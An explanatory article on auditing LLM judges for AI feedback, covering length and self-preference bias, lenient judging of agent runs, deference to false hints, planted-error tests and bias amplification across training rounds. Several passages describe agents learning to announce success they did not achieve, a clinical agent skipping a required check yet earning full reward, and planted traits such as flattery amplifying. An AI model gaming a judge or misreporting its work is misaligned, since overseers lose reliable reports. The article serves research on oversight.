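Another useful test is to shorten answers by removing content, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) did. Three of its five judges favoured answers padded with filler, but the same three preferred a complete answer to a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. So they were both sensitive to quality and biased toward length.

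The bias toward longer answers is much weaker in good judges. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers assembled from true and false statements, and added empty clauses regardless of how many statements were true. Llama-3.1-8B found only half of the five best answers among 30, but 82% of them after a correction for length. The correction was valid here because the test was built so that length and quality were unrelated. It made no difference for the strongest judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, padding changed at most 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for six of seven LLM judges, and 16 in 100 for the seventh.

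### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference matters for AI feedback because the judge is often the model in training or a closely related model. It is hard to measure because a judge may choose its own answers simply because they are better.

The best-known early evidence of self-preference comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of people. For each pair of models, the scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1, which can't happen if both judges estimate the same quality. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work better, self-preference rose in proportion. But summaries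 have no answer key, so the study couldn't show which of these preferences were mistakes. The judges' choices also depended on the order of the summaries, and Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when that order changed.

Chen, Wei and colleagues used an answer key to separate justified from harmful self-preference. On the maths problems, when the two strongest judges chose their own answers, those answers were right about 97% and 95% of the time. But Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

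Both results can hold because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge chooses it in 912 of them. In the other 40 pairs its own answer is wrong, but the judge still chooses it in 34, or 85%. The judge therefore chooses its own answer 946 times, and that answer is right 912 times, or 96%. A developer who looked only at the 96% would miss how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong.

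Even the 86% doesn't prove that the judge favours its own work. The questions it got wrong are the ones it finds hard, and it might have picked a wrong answer to them whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For each question that the judge got wrong, they replaced its answer with a wrong answer from another model and kept the competing answer the same. Self-preference is then the difference

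$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's wrong answer})$$

On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% and other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance. They estimated that question difficulty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in such studies.

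Some self-preference remained. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. But a panel of three other LLMs decided which answers were inferior, so this is weaker evidence than a result based on an answer key. The control is also imperfect. When a judge and another model make different mistakes on a question, the judge may favour its own answer because it fits the judge's beliefs about the question better, regardless of who wrote it.

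Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for self-preference in a different way. A 2025 study by Walter Laurito and colleagues had five models write descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a person. This gives a five-by-five table for each type of item, to which Żatuchin fitted

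$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how often model $j$ chose the text by model $i$ over the human text. The term $a_i$ is how much all five models favor model $i$'s writing, $b_j$ is model $j$'s general preference for AI text, and $\gamma$ is the extra preference a model has for its own writing. Any quality that all five models respond to is included in $a_i$, so this method can separate self-preference from shared preferences without an answer key.

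The own-model premium $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test it, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as the author in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large (p = 0.14). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a premium that large is unlikely, but 2 or 3 points is still possible. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the question bears on the company's business.

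All five models strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. An auditor who tests a judge only for self-preference could therefore miss a much larger bias that it shares with other models.

### Judges that accept unfinished work

AI agents that operate a computer produce a different kind of checkable result, such as whether a file is in the right folder. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recordings of agents working on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Many of these tasks had no automatic test, so three people labelled each recording as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. Twenty-seven AI judges then gave their own verdicts based on the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and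 the last five screenshots.

The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Failed runs made up 57% of the set, which gave the judges more chances to accept wrongly, but the ratio is still about 2.3 to one after adjusting for that. Every judge's most common error was accepting a task that the agent had left incomplete.

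| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% |

The most accurate judge scored 69.7% on 284 difficult recordings, most of which had divided the human labellers. A judge that rejected every recording would have done about as well, since 70% of them showed failed runs. Qwen3-VL-30B identified 1.5% of the failures.

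Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account of its work. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to announce success without achieving it. Changing which screenshots the judges saw barely changed accuracy, but removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. This evidence is indirect, because the text also contains real information, such as what the agent typed. The auditor could test the explanation better with a crossed design, taking successful and failed runs and making two versions of each run that differ only in whether the closing message claims success.

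Cost makes the problem worse. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8, and many of the cheaper judges are far more lenient. They trained their own small judge on about 100,000 AI verdicts, keeping only recordings on which several strong judges almost all agreed. Training raised the share of failed runs it rejected in the main set from 60% to 86%, so AI labels can reduce a bias if developers select them well. On the difficult set, however, it still accepted 42% of the failures, and selecting labels by agreement cannot remove errors that the strong judges share.

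### A hint about the expected verdict

Judges often receive more than the work itself, and the prompt may include a reviewer's comment or a cheaper judge's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a note is wrong. Its judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, and automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts for about 980 agent runs from five datasets.

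Each judge first assessed every run three times without a note, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite result. The table shows what happened to the verdicts that were right at first. The last column gives the accuracy each judge would have had if it had received the note only when its first verdict was right.

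| Judge | Right without the note | Overturned by the note | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

The judge that was most accurate without the note was the least accurate with it, so anyone choosing by an ordinary accuracy test would have picked the wrong judge for a pipeline that passes such notes along. The share of correct verdicts that judges changed also varied widely between datasets. Sonnet 4.6 changed 10 of 393 on software fixes from SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen3-235B changed 36 of 47 on a set of database tasks.

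A much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the run, overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average. Part of this may be ordinary variation, since Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge on the same input could change 6% to 9% of its verdicts, although a majority of three runs should be steadier than a single run.

Because the automatic checks had established which runs succeeded, Brown and colleagues could also compare the effects of false claims of failure and false claims of success. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned correct verdicts more often. Across those four, they overturned 55% of Opus 4.7's correct acceptances, while false claims of success overturned 24% of its correct rejections. The order was reversed on SWE-bench Verified. A judge that is too lenient when it works alone may still be easy to push toward harshness, so an auditor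 should test it with the kind of prompt it receives in use.

The judges usually had the evidence they needed. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful changes, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and still gave the verdict stated in the note. In one case it confirmed that all 200 customer records were in the database but still failed the run. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful changes from 18% to 5%. But it also made correct notes less effective, and they then fixed only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

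Notes like these could help lock in a bias. If a developer shows the judge verdicts from an earlier round, the judge may repeat the earlier judge's mistakes even when it has found evidence against them. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which errors from a list it found in each. When a note attributed every listed error to the run, Sonnet marked 80% of the errors it had previously left unmarked if the note came from a domain expert, and 38% if it came from an earlier LLM judge.

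### When the key is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes, and tests can reject good work or pass bad work. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with the checking programs in existing benchmarks on about a quarter of desktop tasks. Sometimes the judge was wrong and sometimes the program was, which is one reason the researchers paid people to label new recordings.

Random mistakes in the answer key matter most when the judge is good. Suppose a judge is wrong on 2% of items and the key is wrong on 5%, independently of each other. They will disagree on about 6.8% of items, so the judge's apparent error rate will be more than three times its true rate. The key will be wrong in 72% of those disagreements.

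An answer key that is wrong more often about one kind of answer can make an accurate judge look biased. Suppose a judge of computer programs makes no mistakes, but the tests used to check it reject 10 of 100 correct short programs and 30 of 100 correct long ones, perhaps because the long ones print an explanation that the task allows but the tests don't expect. If the tests also reject 100 incorrect programs of each length, they label 110 short and 130 long programs as wrong. The judge accepts the 10 short and 30 long programs that are actually correct, so its measured rate of wrongly accepting bad programs is 9% for short ones and 23% for long ones, which looks like a clear length bias.

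If an answer key has the same bias as the judge, comparing the two won't reveal it, just as a comparison with experts who shared the bias wouldn't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a benchmark item in which one answer was a suitable title for an article and the other was a long, incoherent text with a title somewhere inside it. The official labels gave both answers 10 points. A judge that overrated the long answer in the same way would have matched the labels exactly.

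In the invented table above, the judge accepted 44 of 100 long wrong answers and 20 of 100 short ones. If the key had mistakenly marked 30 of those 44 as right, 70 long answers would remain in the "wrong" row. The judge would have accepted 14 of them, or 20%, the same rate as for short answers, so that row would no longer show the bias. The "right" row would still show it, with the judge accepting 94% of long answers and 80% of short ones, so it is worth reading both rows.

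An answer key can also be correct, but for a different question from the one the judge answers, as in Fiedler's test on MMLU-Pro. If the questions and answers are public, the judge may have seen them in training. It may then make fewer mistakes on the test than on new questions, and appear less biased. Brown and colleagues suspect that SWE-bench Verified leaked into training data in this way.

Crossed designs can partly check the answer key. If the long and short versions of an answer have the same content, both should get the same mark from the key. If the marks differ, either the rewrite changed the content or the key is wrong, and a person can find out which by reading a few items. This check doesn't catch cases where the key is wrong about both versions.

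For that, an expert has to check some of the marks, including a random sample of those that match the judge's verdicts. Correcting only the mismatches would make the judge look better than it is, because those corrections could only remove apparent errors.

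## Planting known errors to measure what the judge misses

An answer key works for tasks with a single verdict, but a long program or research paper can contain dozens of mistakes, and no key lists them all. If an AI judge reports 24 errors in a paper, an expert can confirm that all 24 are real without knowing whether the paper contains 25 errors or 60. If an auditor inserts 50 known errors before the review, the share of them that the judge fails to report gives a rough estimate of how much it misses.

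The idea is older than AI. SAGE, an American air-defence system, used planted signals to keep its radar operators alert. In 1971 Gerald Weinberg described a version for programmers, in which a system secretly adds random errors to a program and records how quickly the programmer finds them. Software testers then used the method, known as error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remained in a program. Crowdsourcing platforms similarly mix questions with known answers into a worker's tasks.

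### The seeding estimate

Native errors are the mistakes that were in the work before the auditor touched it. If the judge finds native and planted errors equally easily, then

$$\text{native errors} = \text{native errors found} \times \frac{\text{planted}}{\text{planted found}}$$

Suppose the auditor plants 50 errors, and the judge finds 40 of them along with 24 native errors. The judge found 80% of the planted errors, so the 24 should be about 80% of the native ones. That gives an estimate of 24 × 50/40 = 30 native errors, of which the judge missed about 6.

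Fifty planted errors give only a rough catch rate. The judge caught 40 of them, and the 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 67% to 89%. The judge also caught 24 native errors, so the total number of native errors is between 27 and 36 if they are as easy to catch as the planted ones. That assumption matters much more than the sampling error. If the judge is only half as likely to catch a native error, it catches 40% of them, so there are 60 and it missed 36. An auditor can't distinguish these two cases, because both produce the same counts of 40 planted and 24 native errors caught.

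The 24 also have to be real errors. If experts find that 6 of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 30 to 22.5.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests refining the method by making a separate estimate for each type of error. If the judge catches 10% of the planted errors of some type, the auditor takes the number of errors of that type that the judge found but nobody planted, and multiplies it by ten. Litvak points out that this fails for types the judge never catches, since there is no count to multiply.

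### How OpenAI's contractors planted bugs

The best-known use of planted errors in AI feedback is an OpenAI study from 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on the problems in the answer. Its purpose was to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

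1. A contractor took an answer from ChatGPT that consisted mainly of Python code and edited it to insert subtle bugs.
2. The contractor described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran an LLM critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor ranked three AI critiques and their own description, and rated whether each critique mentioned the bug, missed other serious problems or reported problems that did not exist.

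McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the check against the critic, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. It also biased the sample, since a critic's miss rate will be higher on bugs chosen because it sometimes misses them than on all the bugs the contractors thought of. Such bugs are useful for comparing reviewers but a poor basis for a seeding estimate.

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors from the same pool review the code without AI help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They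 describe these contractors as typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, and think some people could surely beat the models.

The researchers also tested the critics on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a rater had already caught. These were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to find. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs, compared with more than 80% on inserted bugs. Neither set represents ChatGPT's natural errors as a whole, because people invented the inserted bugs and the natural set leaves out every bug that the original rater missed.

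Training on inserted bugs also changed what CriticGPT looked for. Its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A developer who trained a judge on planted errors and tested it only on similar ones would not have noticed this gap. A later version of CriticGPT used a search procedure to produce longer critiques, which improved results on both inserted and natural bugs.

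CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts had a rate between CriticGPT's and the human reviewers', and their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone. In general, critics that reported more imaginary bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug.

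A separate experiment used natural errors in much harder code. The researchers collected solutions to programming-contest problems, gave contractors a correct and an incorrect one with AI critiques, and asked which was correct. The critiques came from an early critic and didn't help significantly. The difficulty of the problems may explain this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a critic that finds planted bugs well will also find natural ones in harder work.

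### Errors written by an AI

Paying people to insert errors is slow, so newer benchmarks often have a language model write them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 research papers from eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. They wanted to know how many of these errors AI reviewers would catch.

A program first picked out equations, proofs and paragraphs that could hold an error. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the altered text, for example by removing a condition that a theorem needs to be true, and explained why the new text was wrong. After an automatic check for broken formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discarded edits that looked like typos or that it couldn't confirm as errors. The rest went into the papers, a median of 46 per paper. An error counted as caught if one of the reviewer's comments quoted the altered passage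 and Gemini judged that the comment explained the same mistake.

The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. The table compares it with a single prompt to the same model, GPT-5.5, and with the commercial service Reviewer3. The figures cover the 24 papers on which the researchers ran the most expensive models.

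| Planted error | OpenAIReview | Single prompt | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 85.2% | 67.0% | 35.4% |
| False claim | 83.3% | 67.0% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Small change to a formula | 47.3% | 45.8% | 18.8% |
| All | 71.6% | 59.8% | 26.5% |

Reviewer3 usually makes only 5 to 10 comments per paper, so it can't list dozens of errors, and its low score is weak evidence of whether it finds the most important ones. Running OpenAIReview with six different models and pooling the results raised the share of errors caught to 83.3%.

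Some of the planted errors may not be errors. One of the researchers examined 40 of them and judged 33 (82.5%) valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. One faulty edit garbled a number instead of changing its value. OpenAIReview flagged 71.6% of all the edits. If 17.5% of the edits are invalid and it flagged none of those, it caught 87% of the valid errors (71.6/82.5). If it flagged all of the invalid ones, it caught 66%. The 82.5% is uncertain too, since a sample of 40 gives a 95% interval of 68% to 91%.

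Nguyen and colleagues warn of a more serious problem: the models that wrote and checked the errors may have the same biases as the models under test, so the errors may be of kinds that LLMs easily notice. The catch rate would then overstate how often the models catch the errors that human experts care about most. The 82.5% doesn't rule this out, because a valid error can still be unusually easy for an LLM to spot.

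The filtering step probably makes this worse. Sonnet kept an edit only if it could identify something in the text that made the edit wrong. It was given the original wording, which made its job easier than a reviewer's, but any errors it still couldn't recognise were left out of the benchmark. OpenAI's contractors did the opposite, keeping bugs that an LLM sometimes missed. The catch rate is therefore likely to be too high in the Sonnet-filtered study and too low in OpenAI's, and neither rate can be used in the seeding formula without evidence from natural errors.

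### Can a judge recognise a planted error?

A judge might also flag a planted error because the passage reads oddly, without understanding what is wrong with it. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had LLMs insert 1,164 contradictions into AI conference papers and asked people to rate 50 of them for naturalness. The raters said 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A judge with web access could find the original paper and compare it with the altered one. Published test papers may also leak into later models' training data.

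McAleese and colleagues tested whether the contractors' edits were recognisable by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy improved smoothly with size, which suggests that the edits left no simple trace. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. However, a large classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it found the bug or recognised the style of the edit.

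An auditor can use harmless edits to check whether the judge is responding to the planted errors or to the editing itself. The person or model that plants the errors also rewrites some passages without changing their meaning. If the judge flags those passages more often than the originals, it is reacting to the editing.

The number of errors can also be a clue, because a paper with 46 planted errors is unusual, and a reviewer that has found several may look harder for more. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore made three altered copies of each paper, with only four errors in each. They found no sign that a glaring error drew attention away from a subtle one in the same copy, but they would have needed copies with a single error to learn whether the presence of other errors matters.

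### Clean copies and false alarms

A judge can raise its catch rate by making more comments. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 of them with 704 comments, while Reviewer3 caught 30 with 125 comments. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were correct, so we can't tell from this test which reviewer is more useful.

A judge can catch planted errors by rejecting many answers indiscriminately. To measure this, the test also includes clean answers, which have nothing planted in them. Suppose a judge rejects 80 of 100 answers that contain a planted error. If it also rejects 10 of 100 clean answers, Youden's J, the difference between the two rejection rates, is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If it rejects 60 of the clean answers, J is only 0.2, because a judge that rejected 60% of answers at random would already catch about 60 of the 80 planted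 errors it caught.

A "clean" copy of a long document has no planted errors, but a real paper has errors of its own, so a complaint about the clean copy may be correct. Zubeldia and colleagues gave 12 AI reviewers the clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers (one system reviewed only the astrophysics papers). They then classified each definite complaint as correct, clearly false or ambiguous, using LLM panels to read the paper or the cited sources and software to check the numbers and the maths.

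Every system except two small open-weight models had a false-alarm rate below 9% on astrophysics. On machine learning, three of the other nine systems had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. Complaints about maths were the least reliable. The checks found 30% of them false on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. But the researchers checked the maths complaints with a module from Skepthical, their own reviewer and one of the 12 systems tested, so any mistakes in that module could favour Skepthical.

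These rates are shares of complaints, so they can rise while the number of false alarms falls. When GPT-5.5 received a longer, more detailed prompt for the machine-learning papers, its false alarms fell from 12 to 9, but its total complaints fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. An auditor should also report the number of false alarms per document.

Pairing each altered document with its clean original also helps identify real catches. If the judge makes the same complaint about both copies, it wasn't responding to the planted error.

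The program that matches complaints to planted errors needs testing too, since it is usually another LLM. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which plants one logical error at a time, 12% of the matches were wrong, typically because a comment addressed the altered claim but not the actual mistake. Teo and colleagues tested their matching model, OpenAI's o3, on unaltered papers, where it should never report a catch, and it was right 99.9% of the time. But it recognised only 86.8% of one reviewer's real catches. At that rate, a reviewer that catches 70% of the errors would appear to catch 61%.

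### Finding a selective blind spot

A judge with a good overall catch rate may still miss nearly every error of one type. A model trained on its feedback could learn from this bias that such errors aren't penalized. Planting several types of error and scoring each separately reveals the bias, and a severe one takes few items to find. A judge that catches 80% of errors would catch four or fewer out of ten only 0.6% of the time, so a result that low for one type is strong evidence that the judge misses it unusually often.

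Zubeldia and colleagues planted about 45 errors of each of four types in each field. The table shows the share caught by GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt and by Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, machine learning | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citation | 57.8% | 18.2% | 46.7% |
| Wrong number | 91.1% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
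| Wrong maths | 91.1% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| General issue | 84.4% | 72.7% | 82.2% |

GPT-5.5's weakness with citations is much worse in astrophysics than in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think models know the machine-learning literature better, and that more of the citation errors planted in that field were detectable from general knowledge. Access to the literature didn't solve the problem by itself. The coding agent Claude Code could download papers but never did in the astrophysics runs, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors. The researchers did not match difficulty across error types, so citation errors may have been harder to catch. Comparing two reviewers on the same errors avoids this problem, and Skepthical caught more than twice as many citation errors as GPT-5.5.

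A judge cannot detect some errors without the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range, it flagged the answer. On a larger set of labelled claims, the paper's three judges had a J of at most 0.17 without the source and at least 0.55 with it. Auditors should therefore give the judge exactly the material it receives in normal use, even if that makes some planted errors impossible to detect.

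Models can also fail to notice when information is missing. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models, so he also deleted important statements, such as an explanation of how a study calculated its main measure. The best reviewer caught 71 of the 100 errors in the final set, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no reviewer asked whether they had left any out.

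Planted errors can also help find naturally occurring ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of them but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A majority vote of LLM judges caught 87% of the faults, and combining it with a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. Running the checker on 587 unaltered records that the grader had accepted revealed nine in which the agent correctly decided not to place an order but never looked up the laboratory result it needed to justify that decision. A model trained on the grader's verdicts would have received full reward for all nine.

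## Repeating the audit across training rounds

Expert labels, answer keys and planted errors measure a judge's bias at one moment. The bias may have disappeared or grown by the next round of training. To show that it is locked in, an auditor has to measure it again after later rounds and keep the results comparable as both the judge and the answers change.

### Decay, persistence and amplification

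Let $b_t$ be the size of the bias after round $t$. For a length bias, $b_t$ could be the share of long wrong answers that the judge accepts minus the share of short wrong ones. The earlier invented example had rates of 44% and 20%, so its bias is 24 points. The bias decays if $b_t$ shrinks toward zero, persists if it stays about the same, and amplifies if it grows.

Sampling noise makes it hard to tell whether the bias has persisted or changed. Suppose the next audit finds 32% and 20%, so the bias seems to have halved to 12 points. If each audit used 100 unrelated answers of each kind, the 95% interval for the change is about plus or minus 17 points, so the bias may not have changed. But a non-significant change doesn't prove that the bias persisted, since a small audit would miss most changes. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a change matters, say 10 points, and call the bias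 persistent only if the whole interval for the change lies between −10 and +10 points.

A bias that persists across rounds is locked in only if it persists because nothing in the training loop contradicts it. The auditor can test this by running a second copy of the loop in which experts supply some of the labels. If the bias decays in the copy but persists in the original, it probably persists because nothing in the original contradicts it.

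### Seeded traits over many rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models a trait and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The seven traits included flattery, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the score of the first model given the trait.

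| Training method | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat answers | The initial model | Mostly decay or persistence |
| Fine-tuning on documents | The initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO | The previous cycle's model | Amplification in a wide range of settings |
| DPO | The initial model | Mostly no amplification |

With enough training examples, the mystical tone persisted for at least 20 cycles of chat fine-tuning without growing. Amplification in the same setting was rare and sensitive to small changes. One model seeded with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became steadily more superstitious, while a model seeded with 26 examples lost the trait almost completely by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated several amplified runs with new random numbers, 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification again. When they also retrained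 the seeded model, only 1 of 170 did.

In continual DPO, by contrast, each cycle's preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so every cycle pushed in the same direction. Scores for the superstitious and mystical traits kept rising, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly stopped this. Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model they trained continually on its own documents showed no amplification. Always preferring the newer answers seems to matter too.

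Amplification was also easier to overlook under DPO. In the fine-tuning runs, amplified models usually became incoherent, and one ended up writing little except emojis. The DPO models mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences grew shorter.

These experiments differ from AI feedback in practice in several ways. The researchers planted the traits, used small datasets, and tested each trait with only 12 prompts. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the main DPO results come from a 4-billion-parameter model. In the DPO runs, no judge chose between answers, because the newer model's answer was automatically treated as the preferred one. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini and were not checked against expert labels. Constant leniency in its scoring would largely cancel out when comparing cycles, but an error that depends on style might not, because the style changed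 along with the trait.

### An unbiased judge can still produce a biased model

The auditor also has to track what the trained model writes, because a bias can grow even if the judge doesn't have it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that gave either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't when a prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were.

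Given two answers with similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs, the winning answer mentioned "AI" and the losing one didn't, while the reverse occurred in 0.12%. The reward model trained on these pairs therefore learned to favor the keyword, choosing the answer that contained it in 76.9% of matched pairs. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%. A crossed audit would have found a bias toward the keyword in the reward model but not in the judge.

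Hahm and colleagues repeated the process for five rounds. In each round, they had GPT-4.1 rank answers from the best model so far to 2,560 new prompts and added these rankings to the old data. They then trained a new reward model and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model. In the first three rounds, the keyword spread to nearly every answer. In the fourth, it spread more slowly, and in the fifth, the new training largely suppressed the increase.

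The reversal happened because once nearly every answer mentions "AI", both answers in a pair usually do, so the new pairs don't train the reward model to favor it. An auditor who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that the bias was locked in. The improvement had a drawback, as answer quality rose more slowly in the fifth round.

Restarting from the initial model didn't prevent the bias here, although it mostly did for Roe and colleagues. The initial model already linked the keyword to good answers, and the old preference data carried over from round to round. So a restart helps only if both the initial model and the retained data are free of the bias.

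The link between keyword and quality was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a similar link arises in ordinary training. But even a weak link had an effect. In a variant where answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised their share from 11% to 33%. The share didn't rise when answers with and without the keyword were equally good.

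### How far human labels can limit the growth

If the trained model supplies the next round's labels, adding some human labels in each round can stop its bias from growing without limit. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a limit on this bias for a loop that adds $m$ human labels and $k$ model labels per round and retrains the model on all the data collected so far. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible difference between a newly trained model's bias and the bias of its training data.

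The limit follows from asking where the growth would stop. Suppose the model's bias has settled at $B$ above the human level. In the long run, a share $k/(m+k)$ of the training data comes from models with that bias and the rest from people, so the data as a whole has a bias of $Bk/(m+k)$. Training adds at most $\delta$:

$$B \le \frac{k}{m+k}B + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

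With 1,000 human and 9,000 model labels per round, the limit is $10\delta$, so if each training run can add up to half a point of bias, the model can end up at most 5 points above the human level. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is $2\delta$, and with no human labels there is no limit.

The bias may take a very long time to reach that limit. Taori and Hashimoto also give a tighter limit for each round. For a loop that starts with 10,000 human labels and adds 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels per round, the tighter limit is $2.7\delta$ after 10 rounds and $4.1\delta$ after 100. If the developer instead trains only on the latest 10,000 labels, the same reasoning gives $6.9\delta$ after 10 rounds. A few audits that find only a small increase therefore don't show that the bias has stopped growing.

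Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit on several kinds of model. One was an image classifier trained on images of which half showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which 80% of the new labels came from models, the share of images it labelled as dogs had grown by only 0.8 points. A model that labelled people in photographs did much worse. In activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so $\delta$ was about 20 points. With 80% model labels, the limit was 100 points above the human level, which no result could exceed. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time.

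In one experiment the bias exceeded the predicted limit. A language model that searched for the most likely continuation went from 2.5 to 5.7 quotation marks per text in 13 rounds. When the researchers had the model sample words at random from the likely ones, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. They had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, but the proof requires it to hold for later models too.

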